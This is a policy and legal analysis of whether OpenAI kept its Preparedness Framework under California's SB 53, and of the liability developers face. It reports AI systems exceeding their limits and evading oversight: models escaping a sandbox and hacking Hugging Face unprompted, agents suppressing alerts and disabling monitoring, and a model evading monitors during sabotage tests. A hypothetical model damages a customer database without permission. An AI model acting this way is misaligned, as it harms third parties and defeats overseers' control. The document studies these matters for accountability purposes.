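A law like SB 53 can hold a developer to its framework only if someone can establish what the framework requires. Twice in 2026, critics accused OpenAI of ignoring a rule in its Preparedness Framework, and each time the argument depended on the meaning of a few words. In February they disagreed with the company about when a coding model needed safeguards against misalignment. In July they asked whether models that had broken into another company had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI wrote the disputed words, and nobody outside the company has yet ruled on what they mean.

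### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but it was the first to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, including one in which it attacked simulated networks and succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability and applied the rating as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

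The rating triggers a list of safeguards in the framework. One entry calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" "for large-scale internal deployment". According to a neighbouring column on the risks these safeguards are meant to reduce, a model that can get past OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it.

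The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken this rule (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which requires safeguards against misalignment, but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deploying it. The group concluded that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

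The system card supports the last step of the argument. OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of the model, but it reviewed the model's actions after they had happened. OpenAI concedes in the card that this would not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require.

OpenAI rejected the middle step. It wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards. Its "intended meaning" was that a model needs them only when it also has long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, according to indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

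### Which reading fits the text?

OpenAI's reading is plausible. The framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and the row for High cybersecurity describes two risks. Attackers could use the model to launch more attacks, which safeguards against misuse address, or the model itself could escape OpenAI's controls, which safeguards against misalignment address. If a model can escape those controls only when it has long-range autonomy, it makes sense to require safeguards against misalignment only for models with that capability.

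But the entry for the safeguards doesn't list long-range autonomy as a further condition. It already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could have added another. The framework also discusses long-range autonomy in a separate table, which says that OpenAI should require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. That sentence doesn't add autonomy as a condition either. OpenAI could reply that the table takes autonomy for granted because it lists "potential" responses to long-range autonomy.

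OpenAI's appendix gives the Midas Project better support. It lists five arguments that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, and one is that the model cannot act on its own for long enough. On OpenAI's reading, this argument would be almost useless for a model rated High in cybersecurity, because OpenAI would need to make an argument only if the model had long-range autonomy, in which case this one would be false. On the Midas Project's reading, the argument has a use, because OpenAI must always show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm, and lack of autonomy is one way to show it. The appendix is only illustrative, so it does not settle the question, but the text as a whole fits the Midas Project's reading better.

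The two readings have similar results when a model clearly cannot act alone, but they differ when nobody is sure whether it can. Under The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must prove that the risk is under control and have its own experts review the proof, while under OpenAI's reading, the company can do without the safeguards until it finds evidence of autonomy.

In February OpenAI was unsure about the model's long-range autonomy. It wrote in its system card that it lacked "robust evaluations" for this and had to rely on substitutes. Its evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas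 Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had found no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. The outcome depended on who had to prove what, as it did with Larkfield's 2% limit on unauthorized actions.

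### Can a clarification settle an earlier promise?

Suppose Larkfield releases Wren with filters that stop 90 attacks, and adds a note saying that its rule of 95 was always meant to cover only attacks by amateurs. That may be true, but Larkfield could have published the same note if it had invented the exception that week.

Evidence from before the dispute could help distinguish the two cases. OpenAI may have drafts or minutes from April 2025 that show what its staff meant by the rule. There were no earlier decisions to compare, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity.

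The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. A note published a month earlier would have let people object while OpenAI could still add the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote of the rule, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me."

When a contract term remains ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that wrote it, partly because that party could have been clearer. A framework is not a contract, but similar reasoning applies because the public had no say in OpenAI's wording. However, applying such a rule too harshly would discourage companies from admitting that their documents are unclear, and OpenAI did disclose the ambiguity itself. A clarification published alongside a model can fairly settle what a rule means for later models, but it is weak evidence of what the rule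 meant for that model.

No authority has publicly decided whether OpenAI broke its promise. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announces a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company but does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it would make the framework's intended meaning more explicit in a future version, which does not appear to have come out yet.

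### The Hugging Face break-in

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model. No person had directed the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. METR later investigated the incident, and California sued.

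Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, AI safety experts asked whether the models had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it meets either of the framework's two tests.

- **The exploit test.** The model can, "without human intervention", find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must be able to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
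- **The attack test.** The model can plan and carry out a whole attack, using "novel strategies" against "hardened targets", when a person has supplied only a general goal.

A model that meets either test triggers OpenAI's duty to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model "looks awfully like" it had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" of the framework would put the models at Critical. He said the models had worked on their own over a weekend, trying different routes into Hugging Face and combining several zero-day exploits. But he wasn't certain, because the exploit test requires exploits "of all severity levels", which might include a more serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's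 operating system.

Johnston's doubt is reasonable. An attack on one company could hardly prove that a model can do the same to "many" critical systems, however impressive the attack was. The attack test suits the incident better, because the models devised the break-in themselves and nobody had even given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. The word "novel" might seem to leave OpenAI a way out, but the framework's description of the risk gives operations involving "novel zero-days" as an example of a novel operation. (Critics who rely on this are using the risk column to interpret a neighbouring one, as OpenAI did in February.)

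It is harder to tell whether the models had attacked a "hardened" target, because the framework does not say how well defended a system must be to count. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's systems did not qualify. A critic could point out that the models had first escaped from OpenAI's own locked-down test environment, which the company would be reluctant to call poorly defended.

### OpenAI's answer

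OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the Critical standard. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. In the same post, it warned for the first time that Astra might be Critical and said Astra had not been involved in the attack. On 1 September, it confirmed Astra's rating and called it the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI had therefore never given that rating to the models that broke into Hugging Face. It did not explain in either post which part of the two tests those models had failed to meet.

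Astra's rating gives outsiders an example of what OpenAI counts as Critical. In expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. It also gained full administrative control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. This is close to the evidence Johnston thought the exploit test might require. It lends some support to the view that the July attack had not met that test, or at least had not yet been shown to meet it.

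Outsiders learn much less from it about the attack test. OpenAI explained the rating in plain language as an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which paraphrases the exploit test. In the same post, OpenAI restated the attack test but did not say whether Astra met it. The test that best fits the July incident therefore still has no clear public example. In July, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had said that if the attack did not cross the line into Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about "how this threshold works".

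California's lawsuit may not settle what "Critical" means either. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state is suing over nuisance and unfair practices, and a court might resolve those claims without defining the term.

### Which steps did the framework require?

OpenAI took many precautions between the break-in and Astra's release on 3 September. The framework required some of them, left OpenAI to choose others, and did not call for the rest.

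| Step | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|
| Stricter security for Astra's development, from 7 August | Yes. A model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical needs additional safeguards during development |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Arguably for Astra; not for models below Critical |
| Hold on the largest planned training run until 28 August | Arguably, since the run was for future versions of Astra |
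| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol | No. For a model rated High, the framework mentions misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment |
| Public warning on 7 August that Astra might be Critical | No. The framework promises disclosures about major deployments |
| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before Astra's release | Yes |
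| Advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers first | Not specifically. Restricting access to trusted users is one of the safeguards that OpenAI could choose |
| Monitoring of customers' use of Astra for unauthorized actions | Not specifically. Oversight of the model is another such safeguard |

The two arguable answers depend on when the duty to halt development began. On 1 September, OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. If the duty began with the formal rating, OpenAI could say it had met it from the first day. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability, OpenAI would have to show that it had specified adequate safeguards before it continued training Astra. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of the same kind of doubt. OpenAI could reasonably take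 25 days to gather evidence about Astra, and it tightened its controls meanwhile. But because OpenAI chose when to declare the rating, it could influence when its strictest duty took effect.

OpenAI also decided how much protection was sufficient. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade the company's monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this weakness and judged that its combined protections were good enough. Another expert might disagree, but could not show that OpenAI had broken the framework, because it sets no figure for refusals or for how often a monitor may fail.

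### Rules that only their author can interpret

Suppose Larkfield's rule covers only "realistic" attacks, and its staff decide that the ten attacks that got past Wren's filters were unrealistic. Wren's score rises from 90 out of 100 to 90 out of 90, and it passes. Larkfield published its framework but not the definition of "realistic" that decided the result. This leaves customers in much the same position as a secret criterion would, except that they may believe they know the rule.

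Publishing even an ambiguous rule has some value. The Midas Project could challenge GPT-5.3-Codex because it had a sentence to quote, and OpenAI had to defend its reading in public. In July, Johnston used that reading against the company, recalling that OpenAI had excused GPT-5.3-Codex because it lacked long-range autonomy. The model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", he told Nolan, "so where are the safeguards now".

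OpenAI could argue that the framework did not require the safeguards here, because they apply to "large-scale internal deployment" and the models were being tested. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every other use of models with tools. It later said that the safeguards in its released products, which it had not applied to the test, would probably have prevented the attack. Whether the framework required safeguards during the test depends on what "deployment" covers, and OpenAI could again decide that after the event.

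OpenAI does not always interpret its framework in its own favor. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that the model had reached that threshold, and it did the same for biological and chemical risks. But outsiders who can see how the company decided cannot make it decide the same way next time.

Developers can reply that technical thresholds need expert judgment. OpenAI's framework says that decisions about thresholds reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and GPT-5.3-Codex shows why. The model passed all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, but the tests variously lacked active defenders, covered only some kinds of software, or followed attack routes that the testers had planned in advance. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Someone who knew only the scores could easily have overestimated the model,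 and a rule based on the scores alone would have produced the same error.

This is a good reason to let experts judge what a model can do, but a weaker reason to let the company's own experts make the final decision. They work for the people who want to release the model, and OpenAI's executives appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group. The reason also does not apply to every disputed phrase. Deciding whether Astra can break into a hardened operating system takes deep technical knowledge, but careful drafting could mostly settle whether a safeguard applies to every model rated High or only to those with long-range autonomy. OpenAI could also have stated in April 2025 how many employees must use a model before its internal deployment counts as large-scale, and whether a test counts at all.

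## Liability for broken promises, misleading statements and known dangers

OpenAI can interpret its own framework, but a court with jurisdiction over a dispute can override that interpretation. SB 53 lets the attorney general take a developer to court. Older laws on contracts, deception and negligence provide other ways to sue, some of which are open to private parties.

Suppose Larkfield releases Wren with filters that stop 90 of the 100 trial attacks, although its framework requires 95. A criminal gets around the filters and uses Wren to shut down the computers of a small clinic that has never dealt with Larkfield. The clinic loses a week's income. The legal ground it chooses affects both whether it can recover anything and how useful Larkfield's published and unpublished criteria are to its case.

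| Ground | Who can usually sue | Role of a published framework | Role of an unpublished criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A party to the contract | A promise, if the contract includes it | Little, unless the contract refers to it |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who reasonably relied on a clear promise | Possibly a promise | None, unless the company told that person about it |
| Deception | Government agencies and, in many states, customers who lost money | The statement that misled people | Evidence that a public statement was false |
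| Negligence | Someone whom the company's carelessness harmed | Evidence of what reasonable care required | The same |
| Public nuisance | Public officials, and private parties with a special injury | Evidence that the company knew of the danger | The same |

### Contract and promissory estoppel

A contract claim requires an agreement, a breach and usually a loss. An agreement forms when one side offers something and the other accepts, giving money, a promise or some act in return.

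A promise to the public can occasionally be a contractual offer. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English court made the seller of a supposed influenza remedy pay £100 to a customer who fell ill after using it. The company had advertised that it would pay that sum to anyone in her position and said it had put money in a bank to show it was serious. American courts accept the same principle.

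But a framework usually lacks the terms that made the advertisement an offer. Larkfield doesn't ask readers to do anything in return for its promise about filters, or say what it will pay them if it breaks the promise. Courts have been reluctant to treat general statements of company policy as contracts. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), a federal court dismissed a contract claim by passengers whose records the airline had given to the government despite the privacy policy on its website. The passengers had not claimed to have read the policy.

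A customer with enough bargaining power can avoid this problem by writing the framework into its contract. A bank might buy access to Wren only if Larkfield promises to follow the framework as it stands on the day they sign. The bank could then sue over the filters, although the contract would probably limit the damages Larkfield could owe. The clinic still could not sue on that contract unless the bank and Larkfield had meant it to benefit outsiders like the clinic. Governments can bargain for promises too, as California did in its 2025 agreement with OpenAI.

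Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises without a contract. The plaintiff must show that the company made a clear promise, that the plaintiff reasonably and foreseeably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The court must also find that enforcement is necessary to avoid injustice. Clinics that have never heard of Larkfield's framework cannot have relied on it.

A competitor might have a stronger claim. If Tarnbrook spent three months improving its own filters because Larkfield had promised to stop 95 attacks, it could point to what the delay had cost. Larkfield would answer that it had warned readers in its framework that the rules might change, so no careful business would have spent three months relying on them. OpenAI reserves similar freedom in its Preparedness Framework. Nobody outside Larkfield could claim to have relied on an internal limit on unauthorized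 actions, since they would never have seen it.

### Deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

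Larkfield may have sincerely meant to stop 95 attacks when it wrote the rule, so breaking that promise is not automatically deception. But if it leaves the rule on its website while selling Wren with weaker filters, it implies that it still follows the rule. The FTC has used this reasoning for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Its remedies are slow because it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order and seeks a penalty if the company disobeys. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it.

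Private parties cannot sue under Section 5, but they can sue under similar laws in many states. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general can sue without identifying a victim, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. A bank that chose Wren because of the rule on filters could therefore ask for its money back. The clinic paid Larkfield nothing, so it would have no money to recover, though a court might order Larkfield to change its practices.

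The "unlawful" part of the UCL lets a plaintiff base a claim on the breach of another law. The attorney general could therefore argue that a developer that violates SB 53 also violates the UCL. A customer might make the same argument, but SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for its penalty, so a court would have to decide whether the customer's claim was consistent with SB 53.

Developers might also argue that a framework contributes to public debate and so has stronger First Amendment protection than advertising. Nike made a similar argument about its public replies to critics of working conditions in its factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations could count as commercial speech if the company made them to promote sales, even in a letter or press release.

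An unpublished criterion can help prove deception by showing that a developer's statement was false or misleading. Suppose Larkfield advertises that Wren "passed every safety standard we have" when Wren had failed the internal limit of 2% on unauthorized actions. The limit and Wren's score show that the advertisement was false. Or Larkfield might tell customers that no model goes on sale until its filters pass, without mentioning that a high mark on its internal scorecard can excuse a failure. That would mislead customers about how Larkfield decides what to release. But if Larkfield holds Wren back under a stricter unpublished criterion, it deceives nobody unless it gives a false reason.

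Courts usually dismiss general boasts as sales talk on which no reasonable customer would rely. The remark that OpenAI has an extremely high standard for the models it ships would probably count as one. If OpenAI had said that it ships no model that exceeds its authorization more than 2% of the time, a court could compare that claim with the test results. Deception law, like SB 53, therefore gives developers an incentive to keep their promises vague.

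### Misleading investors

Companies that sell shares to the public face further liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the company's registration statement, the document that describes it to prospective shareholders, contains a false statement that matters to investors or omits a fact they need to avoid being misled. They need not prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on 10 November 2026, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

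Warning investors about a danger does not always protect a company. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because the company had warned that security failures might happen when it allegedly already knew of one. Larkfield could make the same mistake by telling investors that Wren "could" exceed its authorization after seeing it do so in 15 of 500 test runs. A failed internal test could make a public statement misleading even if the statement never mentions the test.

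Investors who win such a case recover the money they lost when the share price fell. The clinic, whose computers stopped working, recovers nothing.

### Negligence

A person can sue a company for negligence even if the company made no promise. They must show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused harm the law compensates.

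Larkfield might argue that it owed no duty to a clinic it had never dealt with, or that the criminal was the real cause of the harm. But people can be liable for failing to guard against someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable. Larkfield would struggle to call a cyberattack unforeseeable, since it wrote its rule on filters to prevent one.

The framework can also help show what reasonable care required. In California, a jury may consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of this, but a breach alone does not prove negligence. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule cannot show negligence if the rule demanded more than ordinary care, and Virginia's courts generally exclude such rules. These limits make sense because a company that set itself a high standard could otherwise be worse off in court than a careless rival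 that set none.

For this purpose it makes little difference whether Larkfield published the rule. Suppose the shop asked Wren to repair its payment page, and Wren opened the customer database without permission and damaged it. Larkfield's framework has no limit on unauthorized actions, but Larkfield's staff had decided that a rate of 3% was too high. If the shop sued, it could use that decision to argue that a careful company would not have released Wren, or would at least have warned its customers.

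Causation would be harder to prove. Suppose the criminal who attacked the clinic used one of the ten trial attacks that Wren's filters missed. Filters that stopped exactly 95 of the 100 attacks, including the 90 that Wren's stopped, would have stopped five of those ten. If nobody knows which of the ten the criminal used, the chance that those filters would have stopped it is one half. The clinic has to show that this was more likely than not, so it would need Larkfield's test logs and records of the attack to show that the chance was higher.

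The kind of loss also matters, because courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income but suffered no injury or property damage when a gas leak drove residents from the area. The clinic could face the same objection. A patient whose treatment went wrong because her doctor could not open her records would have a better case than the clinic.

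A related ground is negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on the task of protecting others and does it carelessly. The plaintiff must usually show that the carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on the protection. Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, pleads negligent undertaking alongside negligence, strict product liability and a claim under the UCL, according to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). A plaintiff could argue that a developer undertakes to protect the public when it publishes a framework and invites people to trust it. The developer would reply that it was only describing how it runs its business.

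### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. A court in California decides whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct. Public officials can ask the court to end the nuisance. A private party can sue only if it suffered a special injury that the general public did not.

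Liability for known dangers doesn't depend on the wording of a framework, so a developer can't avoid it by promising little. The developer's criteria may still be evidence of what it knew. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Larkfield's failed tests could likewise show what it knew when it put Wren on sale.

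Judges disagree about how far nuisance law should reach. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant to regulate the making and selling of products. A developer could also argue that judges are poorly placed to decide how companies should test AI models. California still relied on nuisance in the most important case about OpenAI's testing.

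### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. It was the first lawsuit by a state specifically about the alleged cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties not yet identified. The state is suing under the UCL and for public nuisance.

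The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI under the UCL of misleading people about how safely it develops its models. The company had assured customers and the public that it used appropriate safeguards throughout development. According to the state, it said these included robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage. It also allegedly said that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.

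The state alleges that none of this was true of the tests that led to the attack. It claims that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed protections that it uses in its released products, and in the preceding weeks had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

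These statements are more specific than a boast about high standards. A court can find out who was watching the agents and how long the escape went unnoticed. But OpenAI could argue that "robust" monitoring can still fail, or that its assurances covered only some kinds of testing. Much will depend on the exact wording and date of each statement.

The UCL claim also covers OpenAI agents' access to other organisations' systems. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the state cites incidents involving software repositories, websites and government databases, including access in June to non-public data on Australian government websites. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

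For the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of testing models unsafely. OpenAI could answer that the harm should be weighed against the value of testing as a whole, since a developer cannot discover how dangerous a model is without letting it try to attack something. California would presumably reply that OpenAI could have learned the same things in a better sandbox.

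The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, and press accounts describe only the UCL and nuisance claims. California could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, through the "unlawful" part of the UCL. The state also accuses OpenAI, without naming the Preparedness Framework or any other document, of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state means unpublished policies, it will be using them to show that OpenAI's public assurances were false.

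#### What the state wants from the court

California asks the court for injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

As under SB 53, the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 together. But a court can also count misleading statements as violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for hundreds of thousands of deceptive marketing communications about pelvic mesh implants.

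An injunction could change OpenAI's conduct more than a fine would. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could order the company to improve its monitoring of agents and introduce other safeguards. OpenAI could not rewrite those requirements whenever it liked, the way it can rewrite its framework. However, the case is about how OpenAI develops and tests models, so an order might not cover when it can release them.

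OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the leading developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He added that the company had worked extensively and transparently since the attack to understand and address misaligned behaviour. He told the Associated Press that this work included strengthening safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports.

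The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case in mid-November, and none appears to have done so by early December.

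### Other cases and the federal inquiry

Florida sued earlier, on 1 June 2026, over harm to people who use ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and Altman. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The state seeks an injunction, damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If the court grants the injunction, it could require outside checks on OpenAI's safety practices, as the FTC has done in privacy settlements.

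Florida's case against OpenAI depends partly on what the company knew. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. Uthmeier also alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside it while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. If such warnings exist, they could matter as much as any written release criterion, because they would show that staff had raised the danger before the company went ahead with the release. The court does not appear to have ruled on these allegations. Eight states brought similar cases in October.

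In the week before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, filed a much broader case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They rely only on the UCL and ask for an injunction, not damages. According to Mint, they want the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced AI. They do not need to prove that any company broke its framework, so a company that had followed its framework could still lose.

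The groups in Irreplaceable Education Fund quote the developers' own warnings as evidence that the companies know how dangerous their work is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A ruling for the groups could discourage other companies from being candid about their fears, since such statements could be used against them.

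Because the plaintiffs are private, they must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted that staff time and other resources spent countering an unfair practice can count as such a loss. But a judge may also refuse to settle a question of economic policy under a general consumer law, and whether to halt an industry's research is a major one. The case was newly filed in mid-November, and there appears to have been no decision since.

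The FTC has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026, but it does not appear to have charged any company. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. If the FTC finds that a developer misrepresented its safety practices, it could seek an order that lasts long after the model is retired.

### Unpublished criteria as evidence

Once a lawsuit survives early attempts to dismiss it, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, could reveal criteria that a developer has never published. Ho told Myrow that discovery in California's case might produce a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident.

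The public may still see little of the evidence. A judge can require the other side to keep a company's sensitive documents confidential, and the company usually doesn't have to hand over communications with its lawyers. If the parties settle early, most of the evidence may never become public.

Internal test results can hurt a company in court because they show what it knew. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. The court found enough evidence that managers went ahead with the design despite knowing of the danger and of inexpensive ways to reduce it.

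Larkfield's records could have a similar effect. On Monday, Wren scores 3% on unauthorized actions, failing the 2% limit, and on Tuesday the company raises the limit to 4% and approves the release. The shop whose database Wren damaged would want the jury to see both limits. Larkfield might have a good explanation, for example that staff had found errors in the test, but it would have to give it under oath. If Larkfield had never set a limit, the shop would have only the 3% score and would need an expert to argue that this was too high.

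The records could also help Larkfield. If it had set its limit after careful research, tested Wren thoroughly and released the model only when it passed, the company could use the records to show the jury how much care it had taken. An unpublished criterion creates the most legal risk for a company that releases a model despite failing to meet the criterion.

Even so, a cautious lawyer might advise Larkfield's staff to discuss their doubts by phone and avoid setting numerical limits. People inside the company would then find it harder to notice that a standard had weakened, and outsiders would have fewer fixed, dated criteria to check later.

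This advice has risks of its own. A jury may think a reasonable developer would have tested for an obvious danger and written down the result. A court can penalize a developer for destroying documents once a lawsuit is likely. SB 53 also requires large developers to put some things in writing, but they have more freedom over criteria outside catastrophic risk, such as a limit on how often a model may misreport its work.

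The law of evidence removes part of the deterrent. In California and the federal courts, a plaintiff generally cannot prove a company's negligence by citing improvements it made after an accident. If Larkfield tightens its limit from 2% to 1% after Wren damages the database, the shop usually cannot use the new limit as proof that the old one was careless. The rule does not exclude evidence of the test that Wren failed before its release.

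Legislators could protect more internal safety work from use in lawsuits. In 2005 Congress made certain safety reports by hospitals confidential and kept them out of most lawsuits, so that staff could analyse mistakes without giving evidence to people suing their employer. Patients' original medical records remained available to the courts. A similar law for AI developers could protect frank discussion among Larkfield's staff, but if it also covered the test results, the shop could no longer prove that Larkfield knew about the problem before it sold Wren.

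## Who inside a company can stop a release

A court usually learns about a dangerous model after people have started using it. Before the launch, only people inside the company are likely to know enough to stop it. Larkfield's safety staff might decide on a Thursday that Wren should not go on sale on Monday. If they can only advise, Larkfield can launch anyway. If the launch needs their approval, Larkfield has to wait until they agree. If they have a veto, the launch goes ahead unless they use it in time.

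### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The executives appoint its members for one-year terms, so they can get rid of a member who objects too often by not reappointing them. They also choose the group's chair, who makes its final decisions. The Preparedness Framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot block a launch by refusing to give an opinion. This keeps a slow committee from holding up the company indefinitely.

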